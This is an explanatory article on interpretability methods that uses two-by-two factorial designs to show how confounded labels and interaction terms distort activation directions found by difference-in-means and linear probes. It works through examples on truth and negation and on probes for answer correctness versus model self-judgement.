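# Analysing neural network activations by combinations of features

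## Activations, labels and the study of one feature at a time

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network represents internally and how it computes its outputs. Much of their work involves looking for concepts, such as the tense of a sentence or the truth of a statement, in the numbers a network produces between input and output. They usually study one concept at a time, by running the network on inputs with and without the concept and comparing the two sets of numbers. Analysis by combinations of features is a family of methods for tracking several concepts at once. It borrows from factorial experiments in statistics, in which researchers vary two or more factors together to separate the effect of each factor alone from effects that depend on their combination.

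### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. The list has a fixed length d, so an activation is a vector in a d-dimensional space. Vision models work similarly, with image patches in place of tokens. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and researchers often take activations from that sum.

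A feature, or concept, is a property that activations may encode, and a label is the value of that property that the analyst assigns to an example ("past" or "present", "true" or "false"). Many methods assume that a feature corresponds to a direction v in activation space. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), this means that the projection of an activation onto v measures roughly how strongly the feature is present, and that adding a multiple of v to the activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong form of the idea, an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on the given input.

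*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) distinguishes several claims that the word "linear" can cover: that a linear classifier can separate examples by their labels, that the concept has one consistent direction, and that the vectors of simple concepts add up to the vector of the composite concept. Good separation does not guarantee a consistent direction. Additivity is a further requirement, and it fails whenever the contribution of one concept depends on the value of another.

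The linear representation hypothesis does not hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence for and against it, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks encode many more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions can be nearly, but not all exactly, at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful but unproven.

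### Two ways to find a direction

The difference in means is the simpler of the two standard tools. It is the average activation over all examples that have the feature, minus the average over all examples that lack it.

The other tool is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict the label from the activation. Its weights define a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two classes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such directions to study image classifiers. For "striped", for instance, they gathered pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. They then measured whether moving an activation slightly in that classifier's direction raised the network's score for "zebra".

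The two tools often give different results. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why with a simple case in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model encodes truth along one direction and another feature along a second direction, not at right angles to the first, and the other feature varies independently of truth. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, will tilt its weights away from the second direction to reduce interference, which also tilts them away from the truth direction. The difference in means stays along the truth direction because the other feature has the same average among true and false statements, so it cancels in the subtraction.

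In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by planting concepts in images, such as a timestamp printed over photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could compute the true direction. Across three datasets and every convolutional layer of the network they tested, the difference in means lay closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights did, although the classifier separated the examples better. Probe weights are therefore good for reading a feature off an activation, while the difference in means is the better estimate of what changes in the activation when the feature changes. Marks and Tegmark also turn the difference in means into a direction for reading by multiplying it by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary within each class.

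The argument for the difference in means holds only if the other feature has the same average in both groups, and that depends on the data.

### One label at a time and two at once

Take sentences labelled for sentiment and for subject matter. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated 382,884 sentences of this sort from a grammar, with labels for voice and tense too. Two values of sentiment and two of subject matter are enough to show the idea, with made-up sentences:

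| | Science | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | The careful experiment gave a beautiful result. | The kind wizard saved the grateful village. |
| **Negative** | The sloppy experiment gave a worthless result. | The cruel wizard burned the helpless village. |

Each of the four boxes is a cell, the set of all examples that share one combination of label values. A marginal analysis of sentiment pools the examples in each row, regardless of column, and compares the top row with the bottom row. This averages over subject matter and everything else that varies within a row, such as sentence length and vocabulary.

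Conditioning on subject matter means making the comparison within one column at a time. This gives two conditional directions for sentiment, one from the science sentences and one from the fantasy sentences. If all four cells hold the same number of examples, the marginal direction is the midpoint of these two. If the two directions differ a great deal, the midpoint may describe neither column well.

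The main effect of sentiment is the part of the activation that depends on sentiment alone, averaged evenly over the subjects. Subject matter has its own main effect, defined the same way. The interaction term is what remains in each cell after subtracting the overall average and both main effects. It is zero if praise shifts the activation in exactly the same way in a sentence about science as in one about wizards.

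### Why two features can be hard to separate

Researchers call two features entangled when they cannot read or change one without disturbing the other. The word hides at least three different problems.

The labels may be confounded, that is, correlated in the data. Suppose nine in ten of the positive sentences concern science and nine in ten of the negative ones concern fantasy. The difference in means for sentiment then contains four-fifths of the difference between science and fantasy, even if the network represents the two features separately. Marks and Tegmark found a real case. In their statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a direction for "true" might equally be a direction for "likely". Inserting "not" into the statements changed the correlation to −0.63. The remedy is to collect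 more examples of the rare combinations, such as positive sentences about fantasy, or to give more weight to the existing ones. Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions, although in theory a couple of examples where the concepts differ are enough.

Overlap between directions is a geometric problem that balanced data will not fix. Kim and colleagues observed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have directions far from a right angle, so a projection onto one picks up some of the other. The analyst can correct for this when reading a feature by using the covariance adjustment described above, but has to check what else changed after changing a feature.

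When a feature interacts with another label, a single direction is the wrong way to describe it. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a network trained on game records of Othello, a board game for two players with black and white discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on this network to tell black discs from white ones, and these reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% in a middle layer. A black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is to move, so the effect of colour on the activation reverses with the turn, and an average over turns largely cancels it. Neither rarer examples nor a covariance correction would help the colour probe. The remedy is to estimate the direction separately for each value of the other label, or to find a better label. In Othello the better label is ownership, and its main effect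 looks like an interaction between colour and turn when discs are labelled by colour.

This last point makes the causes harder to tell apart than the list suggests. Marks and Tegmark found that in one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, the axis separating true from false statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the axis for the negated versions of those statements. Described in terms of truth and negation, this is an interaction, because the truth direction depends on whether the sentence contains "not". Marks and Tegmark propose instead that the model represents a further feature, perhaps the close association of a city with its country, which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones. The truth label would then be confounded with that feature. Both descriptions fit the same activations, and the choice between them depends on which features the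 analyst thought to label.

### Decoding and use

An activation can contain information that the model doesn't use. Lee and colleagues separate claims that a representation has formed, which a successful probe supports, from claims that the model uses it, which need an intervention. In an intervention, researchers change the activation, let the computation continue, and observe the output. A common intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another.

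Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the two kinds of evidence in a vision model that counts black shapes on a grid. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the patches containing shapes with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching these activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but when they copied the activation of a single shape from an image with two shapes to the same place in an image with one, the model's answer changed from one to two. The evidence comes from one small model on an artificial task, but it shows that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to use the information.

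Interventions can also test whether a feature is separate from its neighbours. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give the example of a model completing "Paris is in the continent of". If replacing one feature of the activation with its value for Tokyo makes the model answer "Asia", the feature carries the continent. If the feature is also separate from language, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French" after the same replacement. Huang and colleagues note that some attributes may not be separable in a given model, in which case no method will pass both tests perfectly.

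Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering also recur in this work. An SAE is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers typically interpret each direction by inspecting the inputs on which it is most active. Steering means changing a model's activations along a direction to change its output. In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Anthropic strengthened one SAE feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to write about the Golden Gate Bridge.

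In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used an SAE to decompose a truth probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They ranked the SAE's features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped between 13 and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So even a direction that influences the output may consist largely of components that barely affect it, and the same could be true of an interaction term that a probe can easily decode.

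### Two questions about combined analysis

Studies of single concepts can show that a concept is present and that steering can change it. Mueller and colleagues object that such studies don't show whether the concept's representation is independent of other concepts. In practice, this matters when studying one feature at a time gives misleading results. If conditional directions mostly agree and labels are close to balanced, studying one feature at a time is good enough and takes less work.

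It is also unclear whether the combined analysis can work with many features. The four labels of Mueller and colleagues, with two values each for voice and tense, three for sentiment and four for subject matter, make 48 cells, or about 8,000 sentences per cell if spread evenly. Ten features with two values each would make 1,024 cells. Twenty would make more than a million, so most cells would contain none of the 382,884 sentences.

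## When averaging over other labels hides or distorts a direction

Four cells are few enough to work through by hand, and they show most of what can go wrong when researchers study one feature at a time. Take sentiment and subject matter again. Let *a* be +1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, let *b* be +1 for science and −1 for fantasy, and let *h*(*a*,*b*) be the mean activation in a cell. The four means always fit the formula

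*h*(*a*,*b*) = *m* + *aA* + *bB* + *abI*

Here *m* is the overall average, *A* is the main effect of sentiment, *B* is the main effect of subject matter and *I* is the interaction term. All four are vectors with as many entries as an activation. The formula holds for any network, because four known means determine four unknown vectors exactly.

### Computing the terms

Each term is a sum of the four means with different signs, divided by four:

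- *m* = [*h*(+1,+1) + *h*(+1,−1) + *h*(−1,+1) + *h*(−1,−1)] / 4
- *A* = [*h*(+1,+1) + *h*(+1,−1) − *h*(−1,+1) − *h*(−1,−1)] / 4
- *B* = [*h*(+1,+1) − *h*(+1,−1) + *h*(−1,+1) − *h*(−1,−1)] / 4
- *I* = [*h*(+1,+1) − *h*(+1,−1) − *h*(−1,+1) + *h*(−1,−1)] / 4

The interaction term compares the two cells where the labels have the same sign with the two where they have opposite signs. It is therefore the direction of the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two labels, so arguments about XOR features are relevant to how well probes generalize.

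Suppose that activations have only three entries, with *m* = 0, *A* = (1, 0, 0), *B* = (0, 2, 0) and *I* = (0, 0, 3). The cell means are then:

| | Science (*b* = +1) | Fantasy (*b* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive (*a* = +1)** | (1, 2, 3) | (1, −2, −3) |
| **Negative (*a* = −1)** | (−1, 2, −3) | (−1, −2, 3) |

The squared lengths of *A*, *B* and *I* are 1, 4 and 9. They sum to 14, which is the average squared distance of the cell means from *m*. The interaction's share of that sum is 9/14, or about 64%. The squared lengths add up to this average because the codes for *a*, *b* and *ab* are uncorrelated when all four cells have the same size. *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018), a statistics tutorial, demonstrates this standard property of two-by-two designs.

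### One formula for every mix of cells

A difference in means depends on how many examples come from each cell. Let *p* be the average of *b* among the positive sentences and *q* its average among the negative ones. The mean of the positive sentences is *m* + *A* + *pB* + *pI*, and the mean of the negative ones is *m* − *A* + *qB* − *qI*. Subtracting gives

difference in means for *a* = 2*A* + (*p* − *q*)*B* + (*p* + *q*)*I*

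So the same network and the same four cell means can produce quite different "sentiment directions":

| Composition of the data | *p* | *q* | Difference in means | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal cells | 0 | 0 | 2*A* | (2, 0, 0) |
| *a* and *b* agree in 90% of cases | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2*A* + 1.6*B* | (2, 3.2, 0) |
| Three-quarters science in both groups | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2*A* + *I* | (2, 0, 3) |
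| Science only | 1 | 1 | 2*A* + 2*I* | (2, 0, 6) |
| Fantasy only | −1 | −1 | 2*A* − 2*I* | (2, 0, −6) |

The difference in means includes the main effect of the other label, *B*, when that label's average differs between the groups. It includes the interaction, *I*, when both groups lean the same way on that label. The usual argument for the difference in means requires only that the other label have the same average among positive and negative sentences. This removes *B*, but it doesn't remove *I* unless science and fantasy are also equally common.

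### What balanced data leave out

With four equal cells, the difference in means is (2, 0, 0). This is the correct average effect, and projecting onto it sorts all four cells by sentiment, but it poorly describes the change for either science or fantasy sentences. When a science sentence turns from negative to positive, the mean activation moves from (−1, 2, −3) to (1, 2, 3), a change of (2, 0, 6). For a fantasy sentence, the change is (2, 0, −6). The third components cancel in the average, and the difference in means accounts for only 4 of the 40 units of squared length in each change.

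The effects can cancel completely. Levy (2014), in *Using R formulae to test for main effects*, simulates a response that depends on one factor with two levels and another with three. Changing the first factor raises the response by 3 at one level of the second factor, lowers it by 3 at another and has no effect at the third. The average effect is therefore zero, and a standard test on the simulated data finds no main effect of the first factor (p = 0.37). If a feature affected a network's activations in this way, the same test would suggest that the network does not represent it.

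### Correlated labels

If *a* and *b* agree in 90% of cases and both values of each are equally common, their correlation is 0.8, and the difference in means becomes (2, 3.2, 0). Its cosine is 0.53 with the main effect of sentiment and 0.85 with the main effect of subject matter, so the analyst will label as sentiment a direction that mostly reflects subject matter.

A held-out test set with the same correlation would not reveal the mistake. Ignoring the spread within cells, projecting onto (2, 3.2, 0) gives 8.4 for positive science and −8.4 for negative fantasy, so a threshold at zero gets the sentiment right 90% of the time. The order is reversed in the conflict cells, where positive fantasy scores −4.4 and negative science scores 4.4. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found this pattern in language models, where a plain correct-minus-incorrect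 direction followed the model's own judgement of its answer in all eight transfers between subject areas.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, created such a correlation deliberately. They took ten concepts from the steering benchmark AxBench, grouped the instructions into five topics, and built a skewed dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. They computed a steering direction as the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the class means. With the skewed data, this direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The score combines expression of the concept, fluency and adherence to the instruction on a scale from 0 to 2. Subtracting the known topic component from the direction raised the score to 0.583, so an additive topic effect,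 the *B* of the four-cell model, is enough to explain the loss.

Two labels can also vary together by accident when a language model writes the contrasting examples. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction for an image generator, computed from pairs such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Steering along this direction changes the gender of the person in the image as well as their age.

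Correlations between labels can distort conclusions about the model as well as descriptions of its activations. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on versions of a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles were red. In the last, all triangles were red and no other shapes were. The probe vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively associated in the first version and were slightly associated in the second. In the last, they were almost as similar as two vectors for "red". Nicolson and colleagues then used the method of Kim and colleagues to measure how sensitive the class "striped triangle" was to each concept. The classifier trained on the second version appeared sensitive to red, but it correctly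 classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably did not rely on red. Because the classifiers' training images contained the same correlations, the networks themselves may have learned overlapping directions. The experiment does not separate this possibility from the effect of correlations in the data used to find the probe vectors.

A feature's vector depends as much on the examples without the feature as on those with it. Nicolson and colleagues also trained vectors for medical concepts in a skin cancer classifier, using images without the concept as negatives. Concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a cosine of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. The pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives. Training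 had contrasted both sets of vascular images with the same group of images without such structures, so both vectors probably captured whatever sets that group apart.

### A label that never varies

If an analyst collects only science sentences, sentiment cannot correlate with subject, because the subject never changes. The resulting direction is 2(*A* + *I*) = (2, 0, 6). It separates science sentences well, since positive ones score 20 and negative ones score −20. But it ranks the sentiment of fantasy sentences backwards, with positive ones scoring −16 and negative ones 16, and no test on science sentences could show this.

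Truth and negation are a real example. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements without "not", such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, the probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. They then tested the probes on negated statements and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing would give 0.5, but in layers 4 to 10 the AUC was close to 0, so true statements almost always scored below false ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled negated statements well.

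Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran the full two-by-two design on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using true and false versions of each fact, both plain and negated. A truth direction computed from the plain statements had an AUC of 0.981 on other plain statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The sum of the two conditional directions, which is proportional to *A*, had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

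### When conditional directions oppose each other

Whether a direction from one column works in the other depends on the dot product of the two conditional directions:

2(*A* + *I*) · 2(*A* − *I*) = 4(*A*·*A* − *A*·*I* + *I*·*A* − *I*·*I*) = 4(*A*·*A* − *I*·*I*)

The cross terms cancel whatever the angle between *A* and *I*, so the dot product depends only on their lengths. The conditional directions point in broadly opposite ways exactly when the interaction term is longer than the main effect. In the example, the dot product is 4(1 − 9) = −32 and each conditional direction has squared length 40, so the cosine is −0.8. The dot product also equals the mean score of positive fantasy sentences on the science direction minus that of negative ones, −16 − 16 = −32, so the ranking of the means reverses under the same condition. *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) uses this identity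 to explain why conditional directions oppose each other in the middle layers of three language models that must track which entity has which attribute.

We can use the rule to estimate the interaction's size roughly from a cosine. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 between the truth directions for plain and negated statements. If the two directions are about equally long, the interaction between truth and negation is about 1.6 times as long as the main effect of truth. In the layer of LLaMA-2-13B that Marks and Tegmark studied, the corresponding axes were roughly at right angles, so the two terms would be about equally long.

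Poulis and colleagues measured across layers how much of the truth-related variance lay along a direction whose meaning flips with negation, which corresponds to *I*, and how much lay along one with a constant meaning, which corresponds to *A*. At layer 7, the flipping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variance and the constant one for about 0.1. At layer 12, each accounted for about 0.33, and by the middle layers the constant direction dominated. This shift matches the recovery of the probes. It also means that a study of layer 12 alone, such as the one in which Bürger and colleagues described a two-dimensional truth subspace in 2024, may describe a layer partway through the shift.

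Poulis and colleagues and Vicidomini call the flipping direction a polarity direction, which could be confused with the main effect of negation. True and false plain statements have the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity could not tell them apart. The early probes must therefore detect something that depends on truth and polarity together. For statements about cities, the product of the truth and polarity labels is +1 when the sentence pairs a city with its own country and −1 when it does not, which is close to the feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

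Some methods that pool the columns can favour the interaction over the main effect. Vicidomini also used a singular value decomposition to find the dominant direction among the differences between paired true and false statements. This method ignores the sign of each difference. With plain and negated pairs mixed together, the leading direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction direction and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. In the worked example, the paired differences are (2, 0, 6) and (2, 0, −6). Their average lies along the first axis, but their squares are largest along the third. When *I* is longer than *A* and at right angles to it, the decomposition returns the interaction, whereas averaging returns the main effect.

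Researchers sometimes hold a label fixed on purpose. To correct biased classifiers, *No Training Wheels* (2025) compares the mean activations of examples that share a class but differ in a confounding variable, and removes the difference from the activations. This keeps the class out of the comparison, but gives the direction 2(*B* + *I*) rather than 2*B*. In the worked example, the subject direction is (0, 4, 6) among positive sentences and (0, 4, −6) among negative ones. Removing the first direction removes only 15% of the squared length of the second. If the interaction is large, a correction that works in one class can leave most of the bias in the other.

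### When a marginal analysis is safe

Balanced labels and a small interaction protect against different errors. With equal cells, the difference in means measures the average change when the feature changes and the other label is evenly mixed. If *I* is also small, this change is similar at each value of the other label. Suppose that *I* is at right angles to *A*. If *I* is a third as long as *A*, the conditional directions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 0.95 with the marginal direction. If *I* is a tenth as long, the cosines are 0.98 and 0.995, and conditioning would add little.

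How small the interaction must be depends on the use. A marginal direction can work for reading a feature even when the interaction is large, as Vicidomini's result of 0.954 on negated statements shows. Changing a feature requires a smaller interaction. Adding the marginal direction (2, 0, 0) to the mean of the negative fantasy sentences, (−1, −2, 3), gives (1, −2, 3). This differs from the mean of the positive fantasy sentences, (1, −2, −3), in the third entry, and it resembles none of the four cells. Whether the output suffers depends on whether the model uses that entry.

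Once the second label exists, checking takes little extra work, since the analyst can compute both conditional directions from activations they already have. When cells are small, sampling noise lengthens the estimated directions without making them agree, which pulls their cosine towards zero. To measure how much disagreement noise alone produces, the analyst can split one cell's data in half and estimate the same direction from each half.

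### Coding, cell sizes and spread

The size of an interaction depends on how the analyst codes the labels. Consider a network that adds a vector *v* to the activation only when a sentence is both positive and about science, and otherwise adds nothing. With labels of 0 and 1, the coefficient of the product of the two labels is *v* and every other coefficient is zero. With labels of −1 and +1, the mean activations for the same four label combinations give *m* = *A* = *B* = *I* = *v*/4, so the main effects *A* and *B* account for two-thirds of the total squared length of *A*, *B* and *I*. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, point out that an AND of *d* labels needs one term in the 0/1 coding and 2<sup>*d*</sup> in the −1/+1 coding.

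Both codings are valid, but "main effect" means something different in each. Levy's rule is that the coefficient of one factor is its effect where the other factor equals zero. In the −1/+1 coding, zero is the midpoint between science and fantasy, so the coefficient describes an average. In the 0/1 coding, zero is one of the two subjects, so the "main effect" of sentiment is the conditional direction for that subject. In the worked example, this is (2, 0, −6) if fantasy is coded 0 and (2, 0, 6) if science is, and these two directions are nearly opposite.

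Geneticists face the same choice when they study how mutations combine. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016) compare measuring every effect against a single reference organism with averaging effects over all genetic backgrounds. They show that recoding 0/1 as −1/+1 converts one description into the other, up to scaling. With two labels, recoding changes only the length of the interaction term. With three, even the interaction between the first two can change direction, because 0/1 coding measures it at a fixed value of the third label, while −1/+1 coding averages over both values.

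The choice of labels also affects whether a vector is a main effect or an interaction, as with colour and ownership in Othello. If the analyst replaces the sentiment label with *c* = *ab*, the vector (0, 0, 3) becomes the main effect of *c*, and (1, 0, 0) becomes the interaction between *c* and subject.

When cells contain different numbers of sentences, there is more than one reasonable average. The main effect in the four-cell model gives each subject equal weight however many sentences it has. Averaging over sentences instead weights each subject by how often it appears, which may be preferable if the question concerns typical text. The interaction share also depends on the cell sizes. In the worked example it is 64% when the cells are equal. If the labels agree in 90% of cases, the variance of the cell means, weighted by cell frequency, is 1 along the first axis, 4 along the second and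 3.24 along the third, so the share falls to 39% even though the cell means are the same. More generally, correlated labels can make the main effects overlap, so that their squares no longer add up to the total. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) prove in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that a unique decomposition still exists for dependent inputs, but its terms depend on the distribution of the data.

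Means also don't show how widely activations scatter within a cell, so a feature that changes only the scatter can't be detected from them. Suppose the activations in the worked example are normally distributed around their cell means. The marginal direction then classifies sentiment correctly 98% of the time if the standard deviation along the first axis is 0.5, but 69% of the time if it is 2, although *A*, *B* and *I* are the same in both cases.

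The scatter of activations can even compensate for a missing label. In their experiment with skewed topics, Xenos and colleagues also tested a method that keeps only the directions along which the target concept's activations vary more than those of the other concepts. Although this method did not use the topic labels, its steering direction had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction, and the method kept 88% of the score it achieved on balanced data.

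## Two-by-two designs for concepts that usually agree

When two concepts usually agree, only the conflict cells, where they take opposite values, can show which concept a direction follows. These cells are easy to fill for sentiment and subject matter, because anyone can write more positive sentences about fantasy. They are harder to fill for properties of a model's own behaviour, because the analyst has to wait for conflicts to occur.

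The analyst first looks for examples in all four cells, then computes a main effect for each concept from the cell means. These two directions are kept fixed and used to score examples from another domain where the concepts disagree. Changing the domain matters because a direction can pick up incidental features of its original data, such as the size of the numbers in arithmetic answers, which don't help with questions about film actors.

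### Correctness and self-judgement

Researchers have trained many probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct, partly to detect errors. But when asked to check their answers, models rate the correct ones as correct more often than the wrong ones. A successful probe may therefore be detecting the model's rating of its own answer, and such a probe would miss the errors the model is most confident about.

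Lu tested this by crossing objective correctness (whether an answer matches the reference answer) with self-judgement (whether the model endorses the answer when asked about it afterwards). These are the four cells, with the number of answers to mathematics questions that Qwen2.5-7B contributed to each:

| | Endorsed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 2,139 | 168 (conflict) |
| **Wrong** | 1,719 (conflict) | 588 |

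Writing *h* for the mean activation in a cell, Lu computed three directions:

- *W*<sub>mix</sub> = *h*(correct, endorsed) − *h*(wrong, rejected)
- *W*<sub>truth</sub> = [*h*(correct, endorsed) − *h*(wrong, endorsed) + *h*(correct, rejected) − *h*(wrong, rejected)] / 2
- *W*<sub>meta</sub> = [*h*(correct, endorsed) − *h*(correct, rejected) + *h*(wrong, endorsed) − *h*(wrong, rejected)] / 2

*W*<sub>truth</sub> and *W*<sub>meta</sub> are the main effects of correctness and self-judgement, scaled to measure the whole change from one label value to the other. *W*<sub>mix</sub> compares only the cells where the labels agree. It equals *W*<sub>truth</sub> + *W*<sub>meta</sub>, because the means of the two conflict cells have opposite signs in the two formulas and cancel in the sum. An analyst who has only the agreeing cells can compute the sum but cannot separate the two effects, a problem statisticians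 call aliasing.

Lu used data from two domains. Math contains 5,549 questions with numerical answers, and Movies contains 17,856 records that ask which actor played a given character. Four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B) each generated eight answers per question. For each model, Lu kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers and randomly drew one of each. Lu then asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept the pair only if the probability of "Yes" for each answer was at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. Lu took the activations from the last token of the answer, before the model processed the question about correctness.

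The table gives results on conflict cells from the other domain, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of each model's depth. The last column is for a plain difference in means between correct and wrong answers, which Lu computed without the self-judgement labels.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | *W*<sub>meta</sub>, AUC for self-judgement | *W*<sub>truth</sub>, AUC for correctness | Correctness-only direction, AUC for self-judgement |
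|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Math → Movies | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Movies → Math | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math → Movies | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Movies → Math | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Math → Movies | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Movies → Math | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Math → Movies | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
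| OLMo-3-7B | Movies → Math | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

The self-judgement direction worked in every transfer. The correctness direction and the direction fitted on correctness alone both ranked the conflict cells in the wrong order every time.

Lu then tried the same directions on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, inserting each answer letter as if the model had chosen it. *W*<sub>meta</sub> had an AUC between 0.544 and 0.823 for self-judgement, and *W*<sub>truth</sub> had an AUC between 0.206 and 0.487 for correctness.

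### What an AUC below 0.5 means here

In the conflict cells, all the correct answers were rejected and all the wrong ones were endorsed, so the AUC for correctness is always 1 minus the AUC for self-judgement. A score of 0.300 for correctness is therefore the same result as 0.700 for self-judgement, and is not separate evidence that *W*<sub>truth</sub> points towards errors.

Lu also fitted a regression to the scores from all four cells, comparing answers to the same question. The *W*<sub>truth</sub> scores rose with correctness in all eight transfers (coefficients between 0.098 and 0.226), but they rose more with self-judgement (0.347 to 0.685). Among answers that the model judged alike, the correct ones therefore still have somewhat higher *W*<sub>truth</sub> scores on average. In the conflict cells, the two effects oppose each other, and the effect of self-judgement is stronger.

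The same mirror relation affects Lu's summary statistic, which is the AUC of *W*<sub>meta</sub> for self-judgement minus the AUC of *W*<sub>truth</sub> for correctness. This difference equals the sum of the two directions' AUCs for self-judgement, minus 1. Two identical copies of a self-judgement direction with an AUC of 0.75 would produce a difference of 0.5. A large value therefore shows that self-judgement dominates the conflict cells, but not that the model holds two separate signals.

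Correlated labels can explain little of this reversal, because it remained almost unchanged after balancing the cells removed the confounding. The correctness-only direction consists of *W*<sub>truth</sub>, some of the interaction term, and *W*<sub>meta</sub> multiplied by the difference in endorsement rates between correct and wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-7B on Math, the rates are 93% and 75%, so the multiplier is only 0.18. *W*<sub>truth</sub> contains neither of the other two parts, but in seven of the eight transfers its AUC for self-judgement is within 0.05 of the correctness-only direction's.

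The more likely cause is overlap between the directions. When Lu tested *W*<sub>truth</sub> on held-out questions from its own domain, its AUC for correctness was again below 0.5 in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on Math, at 0.693. The mean *W*<sub>truth</sub> score of rejected correct answers minus that of endorsed wrong answers is *W*<sub>truth</sub>·*W*<sub>truth</sub> − *W*<sub>truth</sub>·*W*<sub>meta</sub>. This difference is negative only if *W*<sub>meta</sub> is longer than *W*<sub>truth</sub> and points partly the same way.

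The overlap may arise because the self-judgement label is coarse. If a model is more confident in its correct answers even among those it endorses, the main effect of correctness will include that extra confidence. A design with several levels of confidence could test for this, which Lu's yes-or-no labels can't do.

### Selection, controls and missing interventions

Lu's sample is far from typical. OLMo-3-7B contributed pairs for only 362 of the 5,549 Math questions. Questions that a model answers both correctly and incorrectly are near the edge of its knowledge, where a correctness signal may be weakest, and requiring confident judgements favours self-judgement. Without the confidence requirement, the difference between the two AUCs was still positive in 228 of 280 combinations of layer and transfer, compared with 252 at the threshold of 0.7, so the requirement strengthens the pattern but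 doesn't create it. It is still unknown how often a correctness probe would go wrong on ordinary questions.

Lu also tested simpler explanations. Shuffling the labels or substituting random directions produced differences near zero. The differences stayed positive in all eight transfers after Lu adjusted for the answer's length and the average log probability of its tokens. The adjustment had a large effect in one case, OLMo-3-7B on Math, where it reduced the difference from 0.334 to 0.180. In that case, log probability alone predicted self-judgement in the conflict cells with an AUC of 0.768.

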